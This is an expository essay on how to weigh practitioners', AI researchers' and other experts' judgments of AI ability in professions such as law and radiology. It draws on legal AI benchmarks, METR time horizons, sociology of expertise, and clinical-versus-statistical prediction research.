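# Whose expertise should count when judging what AI can do in specialized professions

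## What do practitioners and AI researchers disagree about?

Since ChatGPT and similar AI systems reached the public in late 2022, practitioners and people who build AI have often disagreed about whether AI can do the work of professions such as medicine, translation, programming and mathematics. In law, *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) reports that some scholars expect AI to automate a wide range of lawyers' tasks, while others expect it to handle only repetitive, low-value ones such as document review and transcription.

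Most opinions about what AI can do in specialized professions come from four groups. Practitioners, such as radiologists, lawyers, translators and programmers, do the professional work in question. AI researchers build or study AI systems in companies or universities. Evaluators test what the systems can do, and some also sell AI products. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, and need no training in the profession or AI. The groups overlap, since a radiologist can write software and many lawyers now write test questions for AI companies.

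Policymakers need a verdict because they cannot postpone several decisions that depend on what AI can do. A bar association has to decide whether software may give legal advice without a licence. A health ministry sets the number of training places in a specialty years before the trainees qualify, so it mattered when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Courts have to decide who pays when an AI tool misses something. Regulators and AI companies set safety thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model needs extra safeguards, and somebody has to judge when a model has reached one. These decisions depend on different facts about AI, which the phrase "AI can do this job" does not distinguish.

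### Five claims in one phrase

The phrase can mean at least five things:

1. **Test score:** AI scores well on a test of the field.
2. **Acceptable work:** AI produces work that a professional would accept.
3. **Time saved:** AI saves a professional time.
4. **Unsupervised reliability:** people can rely on AI's work with no professional checking it.
5. **Replacement:** AI can take the place of the worker.

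The items on the list don't always build on one another. For example, software that highlights the important clauses in a contract may save a lawyer an hour without producing a finished piece of work.

Suppose a bakery wants to rent a shop for ten years. The lease is 120 pages long with its amendments, and the bakery's lawyer has to report on its terms on rent increases, repairs and the tenant's right to leave early.

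The easiest evidence to obtain about AI's ability here comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark for leases might consist of clauses whose risks lawyers have already labelled, and the score would be the share that a model labels correctly. *ContractEval* (2025) tested 19 models on commercial contracts in roughly this way, across 41 categories of legal risk. On LegalBench, a broader collection of legal reasoning tasks, Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first on October 1, 2026, with 88.56%. These scores show how well AI does on the test, but not whether the test resembles the work. Alexander (2026), of Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI, argues in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* that a high score means little if the tasks miss how legal work unfolds. The bakery's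 lawyer, for example, gets a whole lease and a nervous client, and has to work out which questions to ask.

The obvious way to find out whether property lawyers would accept an AI's lease report is to have them grade reports without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote them. Blind grading prevents loyalty to the profession or enthusiasm for the technology from biasing the verdict. Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* describes an experiment of this type, in which sixteen law professors made nearly 3,000 blind comparisons between answers to students' questions about contract law. The AI answers beat those of fellow professors 75% of the time. This is strong evidence about tutoring, but less direct evidence about lease reports for paying clients.

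The Legal Agent Benchmark, from the legal AI company Harvey, is closer to the client's work but has weaker judges, because AI models do the marking. According to Mercor's *Harvey LAB*, practising lawyers broke real client matters into the tasks a partner would give an associate, then wrote the criteria that a partner or client would check. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a run dated November 19, Google's Gemini 4 Argon met 97.1% of the criteria on real-estate tasks. Many partners would probably accept a draft like that the way they accept an associate's, sending it back with corrections. Human first drafts are also far from perfect. In a contract-drafting comparison covered by LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025), lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time and the best AI tool 73.3%.

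Measuring how much time AI saves calls for a randomized trial, in which chance decides which people or tasks get AI help. A property firm could toss a coin to decide whether its lawyers use AI on each incoming lease, then time them until they are willing to sign the report, so that the total includes time spent checking the AI's work. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) ran the first such trial of legal analysis, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, with law students, GPT-4 and blind grading. Access to GPT-4 made the students consistently faster but improved their work only slightly and unevenly. A later trial with two newer tools, summarized in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), found time savings of 12% to 37%, depending on the task and the tool.

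The form of AI help also matters. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone did not help. The paper's own trial covered debt-collection cases that the person sued had not contested. Reviewers with AI help were both faster and more accurate, possibly the first such result for a legal task.

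### Average performance and the worst case

If the bakery skips the lawyer and relies on the AI alone, average quality is no longer the right measure, because a report can be right on forty points and wrong about the date by which the tenant must give notice to leave. The bakery then pays rent on an empty shop for another five years. Gizzatov, whose company sells lease-reading software, says in *How Accurate Is Lease Abstraction?* (2026) that, for this reason, the "99% accuracy" vendors advertise gives a buyer almost no information by itself.

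In the November run of Harvey's benchmark, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of all criteria but fully passed only 27.1% of the tasks, because one failed criterion fails the whole task. Much of that gap follows from the number of criteria per task. Harvey's full benchmark has over 100,000 criteria for 1,749 tasks, or about 57 per task. If the private tasks in this run have a similar number, and if errors are independent, a model that meets each criterion with probability 0.963 would fully pass about 12% of tasks (0.963⁵⁷). The model did better than that, which suggests that its errors are concentrated in particular tasks. Under the same assumptions, a model that met 99% of criteria would still fully pass only about 56% of tasks.

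Harvey's *Legal Agent Benchmark In-House Contracting* defends this all-or-nothing scoring as the best way to tell effective agents from those unready for autonomous legal work. The drawback of such a severe rule is that a trivial omission counts as much as a ruinous one. Vals AI's table also lists 44 models but no lawyers, so it doesn't show whether a competent associate would score above or below 27%.

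A test of 120 tasks, the size of this one, is also too small to rule out rare disasters. Even a perfect run would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as about 2.5%. To show that serious errors occur in fewer than one lease in a thousand, an evaluator would need around 3,000 leases in a row without one. Settling whether AI is reliable without supervision would therefore take a long record on both ordinary and unusual leases, with errors weighted by the harm they cause and compared with those lawyers make on the same documents.

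### A task and a job

A task is a piece of work with a definite result, such as the report on this lease, while a job is a set of tasks united by responsibility for the outcome. The bakery's lawyer also asks whether the owners plan to expand, bargains with the landlord, knows which of the landlord's demands are bluffs, and is responsible if the advice turns out wrong. One general counsel in the drafting study that LawNext covered said lawyers are responsible for reviewing their work whether or not AI helped produce it.

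Evidence about whether AI is replacing lawyers has to come from hiring, pay and fees over several years. Comparing property departments that adopted AI with similar ones that did not could show whether adopters ended up with fewer lawyers per lease, or fewer lawyers overall. The first can happen without the second. If a review costs a tenth as much, bakeries that used to sign leases unread may start paying for one, and the lawyers may be as busy as before. Scores on a set of tasks can't measure this effect. Harvey makes a more modest claim for its benchmark, which is that it shows where AI can do all, some or none of a task.

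### Which disputes dissolve

Many disagreements end once both sides state exactly what they are claiming. The same row of the same table can support both an AI researcher who says that AI handles legal documents well (96.3%) and a practitioner who would never let it handle a client's matter unsupervised (27.1%).

Google's NotebookLM, a tool that answers questions from documents the user supplies, has also received mixed assessments. It was among the systems in the Stanford experiment, according to Leodex's *Stanford Study*, so the professors' preference for AI answers applied to it too. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that experienced defenders in New Jersey gave it 100 queries from their own line of work and found problems in 66% of its outputs. These findings can both be sound, because the professors judged which of two answers was better, while the defenders looked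 for any problems in an answer without a colleague's answer to compare it with.

The disagreement usually starts when someone uses evidence for one claim to support a different one. Leodex went from answers for students to suggesting that AI could take on much of the analysis that junior associates and paralegals do. *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024), a study for the legal software company Onit, tested AI models on ten procurement contracts. The best model matched outsourced reviewers at identifying issues, but ten contracts are too few to support the paper's claim that "the era of LLM dominance in legal contract review is upon us."

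Some disputes would remain even if every claim were perfectly specified. Professionals differ among themselves about what is acceptable, so a claim about acceptable work may have no single answer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to grade legal writing, cites 17 American law professors who marked the same essays without a guide. The correlation between one professor's grades and the others' was only 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement. People also differ on how much risk to accept. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer may reasonably prefer an AI review that misses things to no review, while a bank lending against the building may reasonably refuse to rely on it. More testing would inform these decisions, but people would still have to weigh the risk themselves.

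The most stubborn disagreement concerns the future, and whether progress on tests will carry over into ordinary professional work.

### How long a verdict lasts

A forecast that anyone can check gives the probability that a specified event will happen by a specified date, such as "There is a 30% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI will fully pass 90% of Harvey's real-estate tasks." "AI will never understand leases" doesn't qualify, because it has no date and no test for what counts as understanding.

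Claims about the present also need dates, because they go out of date. The trial that Choi and colleagues published in November 2024 tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. A usable claim should specify the model and the month, and preferably the set-up. In July 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis ran its own version of Harvey's benchmark. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 led, fully passing 14.2% of tasks. A later version of that model, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 5% in the November run by Vals AI. The two companies gave the models different tools and used different AI judges, so the scores do not show that the model got worse.

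The best-known measure of the pace of change is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, that an AI completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators estimate how long each task takes an expert, record which tasks the AI completes, and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. The horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported that horizons double about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software, with public models reaching up to 27 hours. At that pace, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, and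 a judgment made six months ago was based on models with horizons about a third as long as those of current models.

Even people who track AI capabilities for a living fall behind. In January 2026, when the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year. By early March, a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The trend is more certain than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that varying the treatment of human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

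An AI with a horizon of 27 hours fails half the time on tasks of that length, so the figure does not mean that anyone can leave it alone for 27 hours. The horizon also does not measure lawyers' or doctors' work, though Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI's use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Critics have answered that his benchmark index may be a poor measure and that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. These problems could shrink the gap but seem unlikely to close it entirely.

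Part of the reason may be how developers train the models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the model's answers and reward correct ones. METR's November tests also included work that calls for judgment, such as designing evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, though within a year the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on that task. Reviewing the bakery's lease involves both kinds of work. Software can check whether a report gives the right date for leaving early, but it may take ten years to learn whether the lawyer should have told the bakery to sign.

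## What does each side know that the other does not?

A property lawyer reading an AI's report on a bakery's lease might notice that it gives the right date for ending the lease early but omits a condition, such as that all rent must be paid by then. An AI researcher would probably miss the omission, but could check whether the model was given the whole lease and whether a newer model makes the same mistake. Both kinds of knowledge help in judging whether AI can do the work, but few people have both.

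### Doing the work and talking about it

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) proposed a classification of expertise that scholars still argue over. They were reacting to two earlier views. In the 1950s and 1960s, many people thought scientific training qualified someone to speak with authority in their own field and often in others. Sociologists then spent three decades showing that scientists settle disputes partly by social means, and found it increasingly hard to explain why an expert's opinion should count for more than anyone else's. Collins and Evans accepted those findings but treated expertise as real and acquired through long experience in a specialist group, with or without a certificate.

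Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, while interactional expertise is the ability to talk competently with its specialists without being able to do their work.

Collins and Evans's main example of contributory expertise without a certificate is a group of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, whose hills received radioactive fallout from Chernobyl. The farmers knew how sheep and rainwater behaved on those hills, which mattered for limiting the damage, but government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans argue that the scientists should have added the farmers' knowledge to their own. Only one group had to learn the other's language, and that group would then be responsible for combining what both knew. By the same reasoning, somebody on a team testing AI in radiology has to learn how radiologists talk and think, but the team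 doesn't have to teach radiologists machine learning.

Collins tested on himself how much a person can learn about a field through talk alone. He had spent years among physicists who search for gravitational waves, which are ripples in spacetime, but he could not do a calculation in the field or help build a detector. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes how a physicist put seven technical questions to him and to another gravitational-wave physicist. Nine more physicists then read the paired answers without names. Seven could not tell who was who, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

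The test was easier than it may sound. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reports that the organisers banned mathematical and personal questions and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. The result still supports the modest claim that a person can learn to answer specialists' questions without being able to do their work. That is a reason for caution about AI's exam results. A model that answers written questions as a radiologist would has passed roughly the test that Collins passed, and evaluators have to test it on scans to learn whether it can read them. This doubt doesn't arise when a model does the work itself, for instance by writing a program that runs.

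In 2015 Collins repeated the exercise with eight new questions and more kinds of people. Markers scored each answer from 1 ("does not know") to 4, for a maximum total of 32.

| Who answered | Average mark from four gravitational-wave physicists | Average mark from two social scientists new to such tests |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 17 |
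| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The groups are tiny, so a gap of two points means little, but the gap of six or more between the insiders and everyone else is harder to dismiss. Although the astronomers worked in the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists, as a group they barely outscored the social scientists. The astronomer who did best had learned from seminars in the field. If expertise is this narrow, "doctor" and "AI researcher" are too broad to identify who is an expert on a particular question. A dermatologist has little special authority on chest scans, as does a robotics researcher on legal chatbots. Collins and Evans say outright that scientists speaking outside their specialism should count as ordinary citizens.

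The right-hand column matters just as much, because the outsiders gave everyone about the same mark. An AI researcher reading radiology reports is in the same position as these outsiders, and so is a radiologist reading explanations of why a model failed. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) gives an example in which the writer is an AI. Its authors configured language models with fringe documents about gravitational waves. One model's answer about LIGO, the American detector that first recorded the waves in 2015, was that the signals were genuine but unrelated to the curvature of spacetime. The authors who were not physicists could not have told the fringe answers from the orthodox ones without help from specialists.

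### Three people in a hospital

A radiologist has contributory expertise in reading scans but usually none in building AI, even if she uses it often. For an AI researcher, the reverse is normally true. Reading radiology papers gives the researcher what Collins and Evans later called primary source knowledge, but *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, an outline of their scheme, warns that such knowledge may miss what is important to the field.

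Radiologists who look up AI research can't easily tell which papers AI researchers take seriously. Collins gives an example of the same problem in physics. In 1996 Joseph Weber published a paper linking gravitational waves to bursts of gamma rays. His early claims to have detected such waves had not held up, and when Collins asked around, he found that he was the only person who had read the new paper. Physicists ignored Weber because his credibility had fallen so low, but an outsider could not have learned that from the paper.

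A clinician who also builds models comes closest to having both kinds of expertise, but may not keep them. In the 2015 test, Collins was sure the physicists were wrong about why to build a detector underground. His own answer had been right about ten years earlier, and he had missed the change. A radiologist who left the clinic to found a company will lose touch with clinical practice in a similar way. Knowledge of AI probably goes out of date even faster, so a clinician who stopped building models in 2024 may now be a worse guide to them than a colleague who uses current ones every day.

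People who bridge two fields also tend to carry across only the part they know. In *Virtual diversity revisited*, Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2025) discuss Marc Edwards, a specialist in lead contamination whose work led Flint, Michigan, to change its water supply. Parthasarathy, a critic of theirs, argues that his focus on lead kept him from appreciating other problems, such as Legionnaires' disease. Collins and his co-authors reply that he solved one problem and showed how to tackle the others. Both readings seem fair. A radiologist who builds software to find lung tumours may be an excellent judge of how well AI does that task but a poor judge of whether it can do a radiologist's other work.

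### Judging work that you cannot do

Most people who need to know what AI can do have neither side's contributory expertise. Collins and Evans describe several ways such people can still judge.

*Technical connoisseurship* is skill in judging results without being able to produce them. An architect who has never laid a tile can tell whether a tiler has done a good job. A surgeon who has read thousands of radiology reports can tell whether an AI's report is clear and useful, but not whether it describes the scan accurately.

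*Downward discrimination* means recognising that someone knows less than you do. *Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) gives the example of a protester who believed that genetically modified crops would be radioactive because scientists used radioactive markers to develop them. It takes very little science to see the mistake. A radiologist can likewise dismiss a developer who thinks that a clear X-ray rules out cancer, and an AI researcher can dismiss a radiologist who thinks that a chatbot looks up its answers in a table. The method only works on people who know less than you, so a policymaker can't use it to judge which of two real specialists is better.

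*Referred expertise* is experience in one field applied to another. Collins and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Technical knowledge carries over only if the newcomer learns to talk with specialists in the new field. Knowledge of how specialists behave carries over more easily. For example, an experienced research manager knows that people who champion an approach often call it simple and ready to use while insisting that its rivals will fail. This knowledge is useful to anyone listening to AI companies or to a profession defending its methods.

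Interactional expertise also allows outsiders to ask awkward questions. In 2000 Collins argued with Barry Barish, then the director of LIGO, about whether the team understood its sources of noise well enough to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish said a 40-metre prototype had reached the necessary level, so the rest was engineering. Collins asked whether the prototype had used the configuration planned for the large detectors. It had not, and Barish agreed that the new configuration might bring new noise, though only of a kind he considered routine. The decision stayed with Barish, who would have to answer for it. A hospital manager with this kind of expertise could ask an AI company whether the version in its published trial had the same settings as the one on sale.

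### Why either side can trespass

In July 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a speeding train into a flask for spent nuclear fuel, to convince the public that transporting the fuel was safe. The flask survived, but Collins and Evans report that other specialists were less impressed, because the organisers had removed the rails beyond the point of impact, which could have pierced the flask, and the wheels of the wagon beneath it, which could have dug into the ground and worsened the impact. Most spectators did not know that these details mattered.

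Professionals and AI researchers may notice different problems in the same AI demonstration. A radiologist may recognise the scan on the screen as a textbook case that any trainee would get right. An AI researcher may ask whether the scan was in the model's training data, or how many failed attempts the presenter left out.

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) calls questions of this type hybridized, meaning that answering them takes evidence, skills or both from two or more fields. What killed the dinosaurs, for instance, is a question for geologists and climatologists as well as palaeontologists. Ballantyne defines experts as people with enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Experts trespass when they pass judgment in a field where they lack the evidence or the skills, as the chemist Linus Pauling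 did when he promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for disease.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an AI system can read its chest X-rays as well as its radiologists do. It takes medical knowledge to decide what counts as a good reading, including how much more it matters to miss a tumour than an old rib fracture. AI researchers know how to work out what the system's past results mean, which depends on the version, its instructions and whether the test scans had leaked into its training data. The hospital also needs to know whether those results will hold there. Radiologists know how its patients and scanners differ from the ones in the test, while AI researchers know which differences tend to make models fail. Neither group has enough evidence and skill to make that judgment alone, so either would be overstepping its expertise if it gave a confident answer without the other.

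The hospital's radiologists could test the system by comparing its readings with confirmed diagnoses on several thousand of their own scans, and they would not need to know how the model works. Ballantyne himself accepts that a mechanic can rely on a quick engine test without running a slower one, as long as the quick test is reliable. I think this objection mostly succeeds for one fixed product in one place.

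A trial of an AI system does not show how the next version will perform, how the system will do at another hospital, or how it will handle cases too rare to appear in the trial. The claim that AI can replace radiologists also involves economics, because the number of radiologists a hospital employs depends on demand, pay and law. Both radiologists and AI researchers may be outside their expertise when they judge that claim.

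Ballantyne also examines how trespassers might defend themselves. They can argue that the other field has no relevant evidence. An AI researcher might say that radiologists base their opinions on obsolete products, and a radiologist might say that benchmarks have nothing to do with patients. Each would be right about some of the evidence, but would have to learn much more about the other field before dismissing all of it. Trespassers can also argue that their own evidence is conclusive. This is rare, though a computer-checked proof comes close. An AI researcher can establish that a model has proved a theorem, though it takes a mathematician to judge whether the theorem is interesting.

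Another defence, which Ballantyne expects to be among the most common, is that skills carry over from one field to another. Psychologists have found that they do so mainly between similar tasks. In an experiment first run in 1908 and repeated in 1941, boys who had learned how water bends light adapted faster than others when experimenters changed the depth of an underwater target. But Brazilian children who did sums correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school. People also apply skills to problems they don't fit. When researchers told pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number.

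An AI researcher who has built good programming tests has skills that would help in testing AI on radiology, such as keeping the answers out of the training data. But the same researcher may wrongly assume that every task has an answer as clear as whether a program runs. A radiologist who learned to distrust older detection software may expect a new system to make the same errors.

Ballantyne suspects that most important questions require trespassing into other fields, and advises people never to do it alone. The philosophers Levy and Varley also think trespassing can be justified, provided the trespasser defers suitably to the field's experts. On this view, an AI researcher can let radiologists define a correct reading and then measure how often a model produces one. Deference protects less against error if the experts are worse at their own work than they believe.

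### When experience earns trust

Many verdicts on AI are intuitions, formed over a week of using it or years of building it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out when intuitions deserve trust. They came from opposing camps, as Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds and Kahneman had studied the mistakes of confident people. They agreed on two conditions:

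- **A regular environment:** the cues that a person can observe reliably predict what will happen.
- **Practice with feedback:** the person has had long practice in that environment and has found out promptly and clearly whether each judgment was right.

Feeling confident is no substitute for accurate feedback, and misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician who seemed unusually good at predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He was infecting them himself by examining their tongues with unwashed hands.

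Practitioners who meet both conditions in their own work may not meet them when they judge AI. A radiologist has spent years learning which shadows matter, but a model may fail on scans that people find easy, and an update can suddenly change the errors it makes. Practitioners may also get too little feedback. Kahneman later pointed out in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that anaesthetists soon see the effects of what they do, while radiologists learn little about the accuracy of their diagnoses. Programmers who use current models every day get faster feedback, because they often find out within minutes whether the code works. But even they may not discover a security flaw for months, and the bakery's lawyer may wait ten years to learn whether the advice was good.

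AI researchers get prompt feedback on test scores, and those scores have followed fairly regular trends, so their intuitions about which benchmark the next model will pass could be good. They seldom hear what happened to the patient or the client, so their intuitions about professional work are based on much less feedback. A developer who adjusts a model until it passes a test and takes the pass as proof of general ability is making a mistake similar to the typhoid doctor's. Nobody on either side has seen AI replace a profession often enough to have learned how to predict it.

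### Clinicians against formulas

The economist Noah Smith has responded to complaints about trespassers by criticizing "squatting", in which self-declared experts claim a topic without having shown that they know more about it than outsiders do. Ballantyne's account allows for this, since he thinks people may ignore astrologers. Squatters are hard to tell from real experts. A track record helps, and is one of the five sources of evidence that the philosopher Alvin Goldman recommends to outsiders. But asking for one excludes people who are new to a public debate, such as the sheep farmers, according to the outline of Collins and Evans's scheme.

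Psychologists have spent decades testing one profession's claim of this kind. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl, who treated patients as well as doing research, compared two ways of predicting such things as whether a prisoner would break parole. A clinician could weigh the facts about the person by judgment, or a clerk could put them into a fixed formula. Meehl found about twenty studies, and in all but one the formula did at least as well as the clinician.

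Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) combined 136 such studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians did in 6% to 16%. Roughly half of the studies found little difference, though a tie still favours the formula if it costs less. More experienced clinicians did not close the gap, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had information from interviews.

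Clinicians replied that they notice things no formula includes. Meehl took this seriously and gave the example of a formula that correctly predicts that a certain professor goes to the cinema every week. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. But clinicians see such exceptions too often. In a 1989 review, Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported that when clinicians were free to overrule a formula, their wrong corrections outnumbered their right ones.

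In today's dispute, too, practitioners stress the richness of each case and outsiders point to a score. The outsiders of the 1950s were largely right about the score, so a profession's belief in its own judgment does not settle the matter now. But they were right about a narrow task, predicting outcomes that anyone could check later, and a lease report or a treatment plan often has no such outcome. People also still had to collect the facts for the formulas, and clinicians still had to do the rest of their work. Meehl's result is therefore better evidence about AI that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital than about AI that is supposed to look after the patient.

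### Who judges and who decides

Even a perfect answer about accuracy would leave the hospital with a decision to make. Collins and Evans separate the technical part of such a decision from the political part. Expertise gives people a say in the technical part, and they have to take part in person because they can't delegate a skill. People have a say in the political part because the decision affects them or because they are citizens, and they can exercise it through a vote, a survey or a lawyer.

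Suppose London financiers had bought the sheep farms just before the Chernobyl disaster and kept the farmers on as managers. As owners, the financiers would have had a right to be heard about their losses, but the farmers would still have been the ones who understood the hills.

Members of a radiologists' association know how often a tool misses tumours, and they could lose income if hospitals buy it. AI companies also have both knowledge and a financial interest, while patients have a great deal at stake but usually no technical expertise. A health ministry can listen to all of them, provided that it doesn't treat radiologists' concerns about jobs as evidence of how well the tool detects tumours, or a company's sales target as evidence that the tool is safe.

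The ministry does not have to follow the experts either. Collins and colleagues ask only that politicians do not misrepresent what the experts think. They criticise Thabo Mbeki, the former South African president, who justified withholding HIV drugs by claiming that scientists disagreed about them when there was a strong consensus. They also criticise Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan for acting as though economists agreed on their policies when they did not. So a ministry could forbid AI from reading scans unsupervised because citizens want a doctor to be answerable for mistakes, but it could not honestly defend the ban by saying that AI reads scans badly if the trials had found otherwise.

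Caudill (2020) explains in *Expertise in Political Contexts* that the separation is meant partly to keep political agendas from being hidden in technical controversies. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics at Harvard, doubts that the separation can be so clean. In *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, Jasanoff (2003) replied to Collins and Evans that somebody has to frame a question before anyone can say which experts are relevant to it, and that how to frame it is a political choice. Her *Technologies of Humility*, published the same year, lists framing among the things that policymakers should examine, along with who is vulnerable and who gains or loses. She has since gone further, and Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo quote her as saying that expert institutions exercise political authority just as elected bodies do.

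Collins and colleagues answer by splitting the framing of a problem into two steps. Politicians and citizens choose the problem, and specialists then decide which kinds of expertise it requires. In Cumbria, officials who wanted to protect farming could have left specialists to work out that the problem involved sheep on radioactive pasture as well as the decay of isotopes in soil. But the specialists got this wrong, so Collins and colleagues would add social scientists who understand the field to the group that decides which expertise is needed.

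This answer works better for some questions about AI than for others. Whether a hospital wants cheaper readings, faster ones or fewer missed cancers is a political choice, but how often a given system misses a cancer is a factual question. A single accuracy score mixes the two, because its designer must decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more tumour. Jasanoff's objection is strong here, since evaluators often make that choice without consulting anyone. They can answer much of it by reporting missed tumours and false alarms separately, so that patients and the ministry can decide how to weigh them.

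## How can an outsider choose between rival experts?

In January 2026 Utah agreed to let an AI chatbot called Doctronic renew prescriptions for patients with certain chronic conditions. On April 20 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. The board argued, based on its members' decades of experience, that every refill requires clinical judgment. State officials refused. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the five people who oversee the programme are AI specialists and none is a doctor.

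An official deciding whether the chatbot may work with less supervision might hear an AI specialist call it safe and a physician call it dangerous. If the official knows too little about either field to tell who is right, they face what Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called the novice/2-expert problem. Scientists often judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's answers with their own, but a novice has no answers to compare, or none worth relying on. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded from this kind of ignorance that a layperson's trust in an expert is blind. Goldman replied that people who can't follow an expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking that those reasons are good. He listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including degrees and licences), interests and biases, and track records.

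### Arguments and credentials

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only specialists can check it at the time, and exoteric if a novice can. A physician might argue that renewing a certain blood-pressure drug without a recent kidney test is dangerous, and the AI specialist might answer that the model detects such cases. Both statements are esoteric to the official, so the official can't judge the dispute on its merits. But the official can still notice if one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman treats this as a sign of greater expertise, though he warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression.

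Grundmann, in *Experts*, doubts that an expert's performance in debate deserves any real weight, and gives an example from German television. In January 2019 a lung doctor and an epidemiologist debated whether nitrogen oxides, which diesel cars emit, harm people at levels around the European limit. The doctor was quick and appealed to common sense. He argued that smokers inhale vastly higher concentrations, so they would die within months if small amounts were toxic. The epidemiologist argued awkwardly and cited study after study. Both men were professors, and 113 people, mostly doctors, had signed the lung doctor's paper. But he had never done research on nitrogen oxides, and the great majority of scientists who had studied them agreed with the epidemiologist.

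The Utah official could put questions to the experts in writing, which would reduce the advantage of whoever speaks better. Some useful questions need no training in either field, such as what doctors actually do now before they renew the same drug, or how the chatbot decides to pass a case to a human. The official would learn more from an evasive answer than from a fluent one, which would prove little.

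Credentials reflect other experts' judgment of someone. A medical licence certifies competence to treat patients, and a doctorate in computer science certifies competence to study software. Whether a chatbot can safely renew prescriptions is a question about both medicine and software, so each credential covers only half of it. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce said that several medical professionals had reviewed the state's prescription-renewal pilot before it began and that many of their suggestions had changed it. That partly answers the complaint about expertise, but advising on a plan is different from monitoring what happens to patients afterwards. An official judging the pilot needs medical and software specialists to examine the same records.

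### Five experts and one benchmark

Suppose five AI researchers tell the official that the chatbot renews prescriptions as reliably as a physician. One researcher's endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the probability that the researcher would endorse it if it were true, divided by the probability that they would endorse it if it were false. If those probabilities are 80% and 40%, the endorsement doubles the odds. An official who starts at even odds would then be at 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. Five such endorsements would bring the odds to 32 to 1 (2⁵), or 97%, if the researchers reached their views independently.

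Now suppose that all five rely on the same benchmark and that any of them would endorse the claim on seeing its score. For two experts, A and B, the calculation is:

P(A and B endorse | true) / P(A and B endorse | false) = [P(A endorses | true) / P(A endorses | false)] × [P(B endorses | A does, true) / P(B endorses | A does, false)]

The first bracket is 2. The second is 1, because once A has endorsed the claim, B is certain to do so whether or not it is true. The other three are also 1 for the same reason, so the odds stay at 2 to 1. Goldman points out that this can hold even if B doesn't follow A every time. If B follows A 40% of the time when the claim is true and 40% when it is false, B's agreement still doesn't change the odds.

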